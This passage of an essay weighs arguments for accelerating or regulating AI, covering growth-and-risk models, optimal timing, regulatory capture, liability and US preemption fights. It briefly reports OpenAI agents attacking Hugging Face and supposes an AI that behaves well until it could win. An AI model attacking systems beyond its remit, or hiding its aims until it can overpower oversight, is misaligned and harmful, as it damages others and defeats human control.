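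Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this first model gives no reason to expect a safer future. The model also assumes that acceleration speeds up everything that affects the danger, including protection against it. To show how much this assumption matters, they suppose that the hazard is $A_t x_t$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology and $x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$ represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the accumulated hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the accumulated hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

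An AI race may resemble this example. A developer can buy more chips and train a better model without making legislatures or inspectors work faster. AI might also speed up safety research, but an accelerationist would have to show that it would speed it up enough to keep pace with the models.

### The policy behind the result

The full model adds a planner who sets safety policy. $A$ is now the most that society could consume, $x$ is the fraction that it does consume, and the hazard is

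$$\delta = \bar\delta A^\alpha x^\beta, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0,\quad \beta > 1$$

where $\bar\delta$ sets the overall level of danger. Technology makes the world more dangerous, but society can make it safer by giving up some consumption. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. If technology doubles and society spends the whole gain on safety by halving $x$, people consume as much as before and the hazard halves, because $2 \times (1/2)^2 = 1/2$.

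People are more willing to make this sacrifice when they are rich, because an extra purchase matters less to them and they have better lives to lose. The hazard can therefore rise at first and then fall, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as countries get richer. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. Expecting faster growth also makes the planner more careful now, because there is more to protect. These results hold even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

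An accelerationist who relies on this result also relies on regulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that a planner might lower $x$ by banning risky production processes or by spending on services such as pandemic detection. Somebody has to impose those bans and raise the money. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly or if speed adds to the danger directly.

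The races described earlier could produce such a failure, since each competitor counts only its own losses. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early version of the research, Carl Shulman argues that fear of being conquered can lead a country to spend on dangerous technology however rich it becomes. If he is right, growth alone won't make governments cautious. In his original abstract, Aschenbrenner also acknowledged that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grew strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminished rapidly.

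### When speed itself is dangerous

Some dangers come from making a discovery rather than from living with it. In a 2025 presentation of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent these by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress:

$$\delta_t = \dot A_t^{\,\zeta} f(A_t, x_t)$$

If policy stays the same, multiplying the speed of progress by some factor then multiplies the accumulated danger from a given set of discoveries by that factor raised to the power $\zeta - 1$. If $\zeta$ is 1, an experiment is equally dangerous whether it happens this year or next decade, so speed makes no difference. If $\zeta$ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the accumulated danger.

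A value of $\zeta$ above 1 means that experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than when run one after another. This seems likely for AI, because a developer who studies one system before building the next can learn from the first one's failures. The following table applies $\zeta = 2$ to the opening example, with the background hazard still at 0.2% a year.

| Speed compared with the original | Wait | Transition risk | Chance of survival |
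|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 years | 5.1% | 63.6% |
| Same | 100 years | 10.0% | 73.7% |
| 1.38 times | 72 years | 13.5% | 74.8% |
| Double | 50 years | 19.0% | 73.3% |
| Four times | 25 years | 34.4% | 62.4% |

The safest speed is about 1.4 times the original. Going at four times the original speed is roughly as risky as going at half of it. *Existential Risk and Growth* reaches a broadly similar conclusion in its December 2025 abstract, which says that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster progress makes people richer and safer.

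So even someone who cares only about survival should usually want some progress, and perhaps a lot. Whether AI companies are currently going too slowly depends on the background hazard and on $\zeta$, and nobody has measured $\zeta$ for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that acceleration may lower the total risk even when $\zeta$ is above 1, if policy responds well enough.

### When progress brings the end forward

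The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that the value of moving all progress forward by a year depends on what eventually ends humanity. This condition is missing from the more familiar argument that, if life keeps getting better, such an advance seems to make every later year better too.

Suppose quality of life would be 1 this year, 2 next year, and so on up to 10 in the final year before humanity ends. The total is 55. If every advance arrives a year earlier and the end comes on the same date, people get years worth 2 to 11, for a total of 65. But if the end comes from an invention that also arrives a year earlier, they get only the years worth 2 to 10, for a total of 54, because they lose the year worth 1 and gain no better year at the end.

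An asteroid would be a fixed end, while progress could bring forward an end caused by nuclear war or resource exhaustion. Ord doesn't say which kind is more likely, and he doesn't claim that progress is bad. In this simple model, advancing everything by a year loses only one year at today's quality, which is little reason to panic, but the supposed permanent benefit disappears. Someone impatient enough could still prefer the shorter future, though Ord compares that choice to robbing tomorrow to pay for today.

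Trammell and Aschenbrenner can reply that faster progress may carry humanity past the danger if society uses its wealth to become safer. But if superintelligence is fatal whenever people build it, faster progress only brings the date forward. Ord also considers advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others. If advancing everything is harmful and advancing medicine or institutions is good, then advancing the rest must be more harmful than advancing everything together. An accelerationist could accept this and speed up protective technology first, but would have to give up the idea that all acceleration is good.

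### How much risk prosperity could justify

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks a different question: how much danger would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI? In his simplest model, society uses AI for $T$ years. Consumption grows at rate $g$, while AI carries a constant extinction risk of $\delta$ a year. Society should continue until

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes $250,000 as the value of a year of life in the United States and $40,000 as average consumption, which makes $v$ about 6.

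He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year at an annual extinction risk of 1%, so $g/\delta$ is 10. How long society should use the AI depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If $\gamma$ is 1, society should use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. At an annual risk of 2%, the ratio falls to 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all.

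In a second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, assuming that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year.

| What AI brings if people survive | $\gamma$ = 1.01 | $\gamma$ = 2 | $\gamma$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
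| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or more, consumption can improve life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one. Andreessen hopes AI will bring both cheap goods and cures, and judging by these figures, the cures seem to be by far the better reason to take risks.

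Caring more about the future has opposite effects on the acceptable risk in different versions of the model. When AI brings infinite consumption but no change in death rates, valuing the future more cuts the acceptable risk to 3.1% for a $\gamma$ of 2. When AI also halves the death rate, valuing the future more raises it above 90%. In that version births continue at the same rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and Jones's planner counts the extra people. In a simpler case he gives, where the population doesn't grow for ever, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

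Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse. The single-adoption model also compares using AI now with never using it, but he says it might be best to wait if safety research could lower the danger. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. Houlden corrected an error in the code in 2025 and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

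### The deaths that delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might eventually prevent most of those deaths. Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) turns Andreessen's claim that delaying AI kills people into a calculation. Bostrom considers only people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live, and that successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

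If the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

where $x$ is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97%. The figure sounds more alarming than it should, because it ignores the possibility of waiting. It also ignores who gets the extra years. By the same sum, an AI that killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% their 1,400 years would be an improvement, since 3% of 1,400 is 42.

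Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research progresses. If the initial risk is $p_0$ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate of $r$ a year, the best delay is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here $m_0$ is the present death rate, 1/40 a year, and $m_1$ is the later rate, 1/1,400. The formula gives these delays.

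| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

In the model, the best delay is longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow and needn't last long if it is very fast. The risk at launch can still be high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has dropped to nearly 19%, because after that, each further year of waiting would lead to more ordinary deaths than the expected number prevented by reducing AI risk.

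The preferred launch date depends on what people value. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the eight-month delay in the table becomes about 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. Someone who also expects life after superintelligence to be much better may want to launch earlier. Old and sick people gain more from an early launch than young and healthy people do.

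Bostrom's more detailed model gives stronger support for a pause late in development. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system and use its abilities in their work. If so, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Using safety tests to decide when to launch can work better than setting a fixed date, because developers can launch early if the results are good and must do more work if they are bad.

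A race makes this plan difficult. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it couldn't pause for two years on its own without losing the lead. Its rivals would have to pause too, either by agreement or by law. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive work to less careful developers, or let hardware improve so much that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.

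In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström attacks *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His criticism overlooks the pause that the paper favours, though the paper does favour moving quickly towards it. In a forum discussion of the paper, a critic worries that people will quote its calculation as general support for speed and forget the calculation's limits. The reply is that the paper examines one moral perspective without endorsing it as the whole truth.

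### Weighing the distant future

Longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, can reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If civilisation would otherwise last a billion years at a steady level of welfare, one percentage point of extinction risk reduces expected welfare as much as a delay of ten million years. Almost any measure that reliably lowers the risk is therefore worth the delay, and the deaths caused by the delay hardly affect the result.

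Some supporters of faster AI reject this argument because it gives almost no weight to billions of living people, based on guesses about what may happen in millions of years. They think a pause would seriously and fairly predictably harm those people by delaying medical progress. They can also cite the earlier utilitarian argument that valuable machines might succeed us.

The objection about living people is a good reason not to consider only the far future. But it doesn't prove that faster progress is better, because extinction would kill those people too. Under Bostrom's formula, which counts only their lives, waiting several years is still best in some cases. People may also care about their grandchildren, or about humanity continuing after them, which a calculation of their remaining years leaves out.

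The possibility of valuable machines weakens the longtermist argument less than it might seem to. If only one AI catastrophe in ten would leave nothing of value, reducing the risk of catastrophe by a percentage point would be worth a million years of delay instead of ten million, which is still far more than five or ten years. The argument is more vulnerable in assuming that a particular pause would lower the risk at all. If the pause moved development to a less careful country and raised the risk, the same reasoning would count against it.

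### How fast a society can adapt

Faster AI progress may also bring few extra benefits if people can't keep up with it. New technology creates wealth only after companies reorganise their work, employees learn new skills or change jobs, and investors move their money. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, when most companies had barely begun to use the earlier system. By one rough estimate, an economy needs five to ten years to adjust to a change as large as ChatGPT, since university courses, jobs and political terms all last for years. A corresponding proposal would limit the growth of computing power used in training to about 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months.

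For example, suppose that in Jones's simple model, developing AI faster doubles the annual extinction risk from 1% to 2%, but growth stays at 10% because the economy can't absorb the improvements. The ratio of growth to risk, $g/\delta$, then falls from 10 to 5, and society's best choice changes from using AI for years to not using it at all.

The trouble with this argument is that companies can skip generations of technology. A business that adopts AI in 2027 doesn't have to work through every model released since 2022. Many poor countries similarly went straight to mobile phones without building landlines everywhere. A better model may take as long to spread as a worse one and still do more good when it arrives.

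The benefit of faster progress depends on whether society adapts after a fixed delay or has a limited capacity to adapt. If every new drug needs ten years of trials, a drug discovered five years earlier still reaches patients five years earlier, so faster discovery saves lives. If hospitals can test only a hundred drugs a year and already have a thousand waiting, discovering another thousand helps much less. AI could face both constraints, in different industries. The claim that extra speed brings no benefit is therefore too strong, though some of the benefit would probably be lost.

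Slow adaptation is a more serious problem for safety. A company that takes ten years to use AI well mostly loses money, but a new biological weapon could kill everyone if a government took that long to control it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, faster technology makes catastrophe certain because safety measures follow a fixed schedule. AI could help officials write rules and inspect laboratories, but elections and treaties would still take time.

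### Mutual loss in the calculation

None of these models treats the loss of both humans and machines as a separate outcome. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define catastrophe as human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, whether or not machines survive. Jones counts human lives, and Bostrom sets aside the possibility that digital minds matter morally. This makes little difference for Andreessen, because either outcome would defeat his aims. A successionist has to redo the calculation, because the survival of machines matters to them.

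If a catastrophe kills everyone before advanced AI exists, it also rules out any future the successionist would value, because there are no machines to succeed humans. A catastrophe that kills everyone during the transition does so only if the machines also perish or turn out to be worthless. Let $f$ be the share of transition catastrophes that end in one of these ways. The opening example then gives the following chances of a future that the successionist would value.

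| Share of catastrophes that leave nothing of value ($f$) | Wait 100 years, 10% transition risk | Wait 50 years, 20% transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.9% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| 100% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

The slower course is better for the successionist only if $f$ is above about 87%. The last row is the relevant one for someone who wants humanity to survive, so that person and the successionist can agree on every risk and still disagree about speed.

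However, the share $f$ probably varies with the speed of progress. Faster progress could raise it, because superintelligence might arrive before machines are self-sufficient and before anyone knows whether they would be worthy successors. If $f$ is 60% on the slower course, the faster course loses its advantage once its $f$ reaches about 75%.

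## The case against regulating AI, and the replies

An accelerationist can accept that AI might destroy both humans and machines and still oppose regulation, because rules may fail to reduce the danger or may increase it. Opponents of regulation expect this for several reasons, which don't form a single consistent position. Some assume AI will be so powerful that no government should control it, while others think it is too ordinary to need special rules.

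The objections also apply to different kinds of rule. Besides bans and pauses, there are approval regimes, which require a developer to get an official's permission before it trains or releases a model, and transparency rules, which let the developer proceed but require it to publish safety plans, report accidents or admit outside auditors. A sound argument against a ban may not apply to transparency rules.

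### Deaths caused by delay

404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* quotes Andreessen's moral argument that preventing an AI that would have saved someone is a form of murder. The serious point behind this is that regulators have a reason to be too cautious. Officials can be blamed for the visible victims of a product they allowed, but nobody can name the people who died because officials blocked a product that would have saved them.

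Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If AI would prevent all these deaths and only lives count, a rule that delays AI by a year must lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points to be worth the delay. A ten-year pause would have to lower it by about 7.5 points, and a safety test that holds up a release by two weeks by only about 0.03. So the objection is strong against long pauses but weak against short tests, and it hardly applies to a duty to report accidents, which delays nothing.

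The word "murder" strengthens the case against regulation less than it seems to. If blocking a life-saving AI is murder, releasing one that kills people must be at least as bad, so a reckless developer would be guilty too. If neither humans nor machines survived, the patients would die and the AI that was going to cure them would be destroyed.

404 Media replies that Andreessen is attacking a straw man, because most critics like technology and want a say in how companies use it. It adds that venture capitalists gain when markets alone decide this. Even if they do, that doesn't refute Andreessen's argument that slowing AI would cost lives.

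### Rules that serve the companies they cover

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result of regulation. A company may gain hundreds of millions of dollars from a rule that keeps rivals out, so it hires lobbyists, while each customer loses a few dollars and does nothing. Stigler pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not let any new major airline start since the board was created in 1938.

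David Sacks suspects the leading AI developers of wanting the same protection. He was the White House "AI czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. In September, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing AI development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He added that refusing to slow down without their preferred rules would show that they were making "another bid for regulatory capture" (The Tribune, *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*).

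Stigler's theory predicts that an industry will get the rules it wants, and much of the AI industry wants fewer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed a broad AI law in Connecticut in 2026 and asked the governor to veto it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The governor signed it. CCIA would prefer a single national standard. Such lobbying doesn't clear Anthropic or OpenAI of Sacks's charge, but it shows that capture can also take the form of deregulation. A weak federal law that cancelled stronger state laws would suit many companies.

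Some rules would also do little to keep rivals out. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A start-up training smaller models would have no new paperwork, at least until ordinary models grow past the threshold. An approval regime is much easier to capture, because the leading companies can help write the test and then hire the people who know how to pass it.

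Sacks's alternative is for the companies to agree not to build superintelligence, which he says is the easiest way not to build it, but antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Each company could slow down alone, though in the race models a lone cautious developer can lose heavily. Samuel Hammond, a supporter of pacing whose argument appears in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, proposes a narrow antitrust exemption that would let companies share safety practices, fund outside testing and coordinate delays. Sacks calls coordinated delay a cartel, so someone outside the industry would need to watch how companies used the exemption.

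A captured rule that only raised prices would be a nuisance, and later governments could repeal it. When mutual loss is possible, a more worrying outcome is that companies obtain a rule that slows small developers but exempts the leaders, whose models are the most likely to cause a catastrophe. The public might then believe that the government had dealt with the problem. This is a reason to oppose such a rule, but not to leave the leaders unregulated, since that would exempt them from all rules.

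### What governments do not know

An honest regulator could still make AI more dangerous. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses short stories about an invented government agency to explain how. The stories are meant to illustrate patterns, not to predict that all of them will happen.

In the first story, Alice works on an AI company's safety team. She fears that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored, but the agency will not approve the model because it has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. Her manager orders her to fix that and nothing else. The rules were written before the technique that worries her was invented, and everyone knows they are out of date. To comply with them, the company must use its limited number of safety researchers on a trivial problem.

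In another story, a small group wants to run a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. The agency refuses it the computing power but approves huge requests from defence contractors, which have long relationships with officials and whose requests fit the application form. The essay compares this with American environmental law, which has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but few similar ones for renewable energy. An agency created to prevent extinction follows procedures that a coalition with conflicting aims wrote for it, so it won't necessarily act to prevent extinction.

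The third mechanism weakens the country that regulates. In this scenario, the United States shuts down its AI companies out of fear, and researchers leave for India and Australia while China continues. Within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but the work has spread to countries that care less about safety, and the United States has lost the influence it could have used to restrain them.

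Some opponents also doubt that governments want to solve the problem. A politician gains little from preventing a disaster that might happen after the next election, and an army may want powerful AI for itself. A state could be worse than a company at making AI safe.

The usual reply is that regulation often goes wrong but that leaving AI alone is more dangerous still. This is too quick, because a desperate situation doesn't make every treatment helpful. It depends on how often rules fail and how badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of mutual loss is 10%. A rule has a 30% chance of cutting it to 7%, a 50% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of raising it to 12%. The expected risk is then

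$$0.3 \times 7\% + 0.5 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 12\% = 9.5\%$$

The rule helps on average, though it works less than a third of the time. If a failure raised the risk to 15% instead, the expected risk would be 10.1% and the rule would be a mistake. So the objection is more serious when mutual loss is possible, because a rule that backfires could help cause it.

Most of the essay's examples of regulation backfiring involve approval regimes or bans. Alice has a problem because she needs permission to release the model, and the exodus happens because the government shuts companies down. A requirement to publish test results could still waste some of her time, but it couldn't drive the whole industry abroad. The agency might also learn from it about the new technique that its rules had missed.

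Colorado is a recent counterexample to the complaint that governments rarely repair bad rules. It passed a broad AI law in 2024 and, before the law took effect, replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter one based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, thinks the new version drops important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A legislature can evidently retreat quickly from a rule that businesses dislike, but it is less clear whether one could strengthen a weak rule as quickly.

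### Power in a few hands

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, thinks concentrated control over AI is more dangerous than AI itself. If a government decides who may build AI, it may keep the best systems for its own police and army. With them, it could watch every citizen and would no longer need many willing soldiers or officials. A licensing law could instead hand that power to a few companies. In another story from *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a law forbids unlicensed training of large models, which ends open-source competition. Everyone then has to buy AI from three corporations, which soon make more than half of all American manufactured goods and dictate policy to the government.

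Power could also become concentrated without regulation. Hammond lists runaway concentration of power among the likely results of an uncoordinated race to automate AI research. A company whose AI improved itself faster than anyone else's could end up many generations ahead. *The Pacing of the Frontier* asks opponents what they think would then preserve a free society, and suggests that many avoid the question by refusing to imagine such AI. Market competition is a good protection against concentrated power as long as competitors can catch up, but in this case they might not be able to.

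Rules differ greatly in how much they concentrate control. A single state-run AI project would concentrate it, as would a licence that only three companies could obtain. Transparency rules spread knowledge of what the leading companies have built, and whistleblower protections make it harder to run a secret project. Someone who shares Verdon's fear has good reason to support transparency rules and whistleblower protections, and to want them to cover government projects too.

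The possibility of mutual loss doesn't settle the disagreement, because some people would prefer extinction to a permanent totalitarian state. They would reject a rule that lowered the chance of mutual loss by one percentage point but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by two. Past dictatorships have ended, which is a reason to prefer tyranny to extinction. But they ended partly because armies changed sides and subjects organised in secret, and AI could prevent both. Few accelerationists would want permanent tyranny, and a successionist would also worry that human rulers might keep capable machines under control forever. So the objection remains strong against any scheme that gives one government or company lasting control, even if it makes extinction less likely.

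### A rival that keeps going

The Trump administration's main strategic objection in 2026 is that China would overtake a country that held back its own AI development. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that Trump has urged American companies to continue so that the United States keeps its lead, and that he says the industry already has enough regulation. Sacks agrees: "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead." The objection is strongest if being first brings a permanent advantage.

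Sacks's own advice weakens this argument. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, on the grounds that they set the frontier. A voluntary slowdown would reduce the United States' lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length, so he objects mainly to compulsion, or to stopping everything, rather than to slowing as such. He could answer that other American companies would continue while those two held back. But then one of those other companies would set the frontier, and the danger that made slowing sensible would return.

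The administration has also been willing to give up some of the lead for other reasons. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. In November the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through foreign data centres. An official who would accept that many exports can hardly claim that no safety rule is worth losing a few weeks of the lead, though the approvals don't refute the argument about China.

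The objection is most convincing against a complete American pause. It is weaker against a mild rule, which can benefit a country even if its rival does nothing, as in the two-developer example. The possibility of mutual loss makes a lead less valuable, since no country would be left to enjoy it, but a reckless rival could still cause that loss. Hammond accepts that his plan leaves "the China question" open, and he would first solve the problem among American companies. That order is reasonable for transparency rules, which slow development only a little, but it would be risky for a long pause.

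### Leaving it to the courts

Sacks thinks existing law already punishes developers of dangerous AI. A developer faces what he calls "massive product-liability exposure" if its model enables a damaging cyberattack. He also argues that customers avoid unpredictable models, so after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it is good business for developers to give up some power for reliability. He doesn't want an approval process to replace this liability, because a developer might then tell a court that it had done everything the regulator required, even if the requirements were inadequate.

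In principle, a developer that must pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and officials needn't know which precautions those are. The choice is left to companies, which have better information, and this avoids the problem in Alice's story. Even Josh Marshall, who has a low opinion of Sacks, accepts in *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that liability is a central question. He thinks big technology companies have spent a quarter of a century leaving other people to pay for the damage they do.

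If Marshall is right, existing law has not been doing what Sacks expects of it. As Constantin notes, Europe also chose to rely on liability, but under rules that apply from 9 December 2026 and treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody can prove it was careless. That Europe wrote new law to make liability cover software also suggests that existing law was not enough. An accelerationist could support the same step elsewhere without supporting an approval regime.

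The objection is weakest for the largest disasters. Suppose a developer can pay at most $1 trillion before it goes bankrupt. A 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage costs it $10 billion on average, which is a strong reason to be careful. A 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage also costs it $10 billion, because it can't pay any more. After mutual loss it would pay nothing, as there would be no court and nobody to sue. Liability might still help if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent fatal ones. Better containment after the Hugging Face attack may do both. But an AI that behaved well until it could win wouldn't cause small accidents first, so the courts would have nothing to punish until it was too late.

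Sacks therefore has a good argument against rules that weaken liability, and a decent one against requiring approval for ordinary AI products. He hasn't shown that liability is enough to address the risk of extinction. Liability depends on victims being able to find out what happened, so the case for it also supports accident reports.

### If the explosion cannot be stopped

In an intelligence explosion, AI becomes able to build better AI, and each generation arrives faster because the previous one built it. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that if this can happen, it will. He thought the economic and military advantages of automation would be so great that, even if every government feared an intelligence explosion, forbidding the technology would only ensure that someone else developed it first.

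People who find this persuasive regard pacing as nearly useless. Halving the speed of progress might delay an explosion from 2032 to 2037, and a danger due in 2028 would arrive in 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and they doubt anyone could enforce one. Safety researchers who used the extra years to catch up would fall behind again once the explosion started, because the superintelligence would set its own values.

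This treats pacing as a way to delay the start of the explosion, but much of the current debate is about slowing the explosion itself. Daniel Eth, another contributor to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares the situation to driving a car. Drivers needn't brake now, he argues, but they shouldn't attach a rocket that takes them from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour unless they can switch it off. Hammond expects automated research to produce, at least every 24 hours, an improvement that recently would have taken three to six months. A limit of one such improvement a month would make the explosion thirty times slower, but AI would still advance three to six times as fast as it recently has. Dean Ball, who signed the open letter in favour of preparing to pace, says he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate well above today's.

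In Bostrom's model, a delay of months or years is often best, so a few extra years could matter a great deal if safety researchers used them well. They could also matter to a successionist, because a few years of progress in robotics could determine whether machines would outlast a catastrophe that killed all humans. The same delay would help people only if it also made the AI less likely to kill them.

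The futility argument shows that a limit in one country can't hold forever if others ignore it, and that slightly slowing a race towards the same untested system achieves little. But it doesn't count against rules about what a developer must check and disclose along the way. It also doesn't show that the result of an explosion is inevitable, even if the explosion itself is.

### Waiting for proof

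The technology writer Ramez Naam takes nearly the opposite view, that an explosion is not imminent. In September 2026 he argued that OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. AI research also has diminishing returns, so each improvement in AI should speed up the next by less. Further progress will require exponentially more chips and money, and Naam sees no sign yet that AI progress is accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly find that each step forward has cost more than the one before. If they are right, a rule against runaway AI would have real drawbacks and would prevent something that isn't happening. Sacks makes a looser version of this argument in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), calling the fear of AI "a panic".

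METR has reached a different conclusion about Anthropic, finding that AI progress there sped up in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guesses that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to outperforming the best people within a few years, because computers can check the answers. Neither argument is conclusive. METR used Anthropic's private data and Anthropic's own measure of ability, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

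That is a strong reason for transparency rules, whichever side is right. If developers had to publish how much of their research AI does, Naam and METR could check whether the fear was exaggerated. For now, Naam is asking governments to wait for evidence that companies may keep to themselves.

Waiting is also risky because laws take time to pass. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and it was still only a bill at the start of December, 131 days later. If an explosion had begun the day they introduced it, at the speed Hammond expects, AI would have made more than 130 of his large improvements by then. His forecast may be badly wrong, but a legislature that starts work only after it comes true will be too late. A law could impose limits only once a developer passed some measured threshold, which would do little harm if Naam is right. The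 open letter on pacing similarly asks for the ability to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown.

Naam's argument is therefore a strong objection to strict limits today but only a weak objection to preparation. It also does not cover every way humans and machines could both be destroyed, since AI that never improves itself could still help someone engineer a disease or start a war.

### What opponents have won in the United States

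Opponents of regulation have had more success keeping the federal government from writing new rules than removing the rules that states write. The usual argument for federal preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject, is the cost of a "patchwork" of state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that the CCIA, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of the saving is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

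In late 2025, Republicans in Congress revived their attempt to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The table below lists the main attempts to block state AI laws and their status as of early December 2026.

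| Attempt to override state AI laws | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | No court had ruled that it could override a state law |
| White House framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard (March 2026) | Congress had not enacted it |
| House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws (June 2026) | It had not become law |
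| Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules can displace state AI laws (July 2026) | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Trahan was rewriting it to let stronger state laws stand |

Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes the June draft as bipartisan. The draft drew a protest from 203 state lawmakers, and in September 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for federal AI rules that would leave state laws alone, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Opponents of regulation often say that governments can't repair bad rules fast enough, and a three-year freeze would make repairs harder still. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," the Republican Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said at a debate in December, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States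 Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

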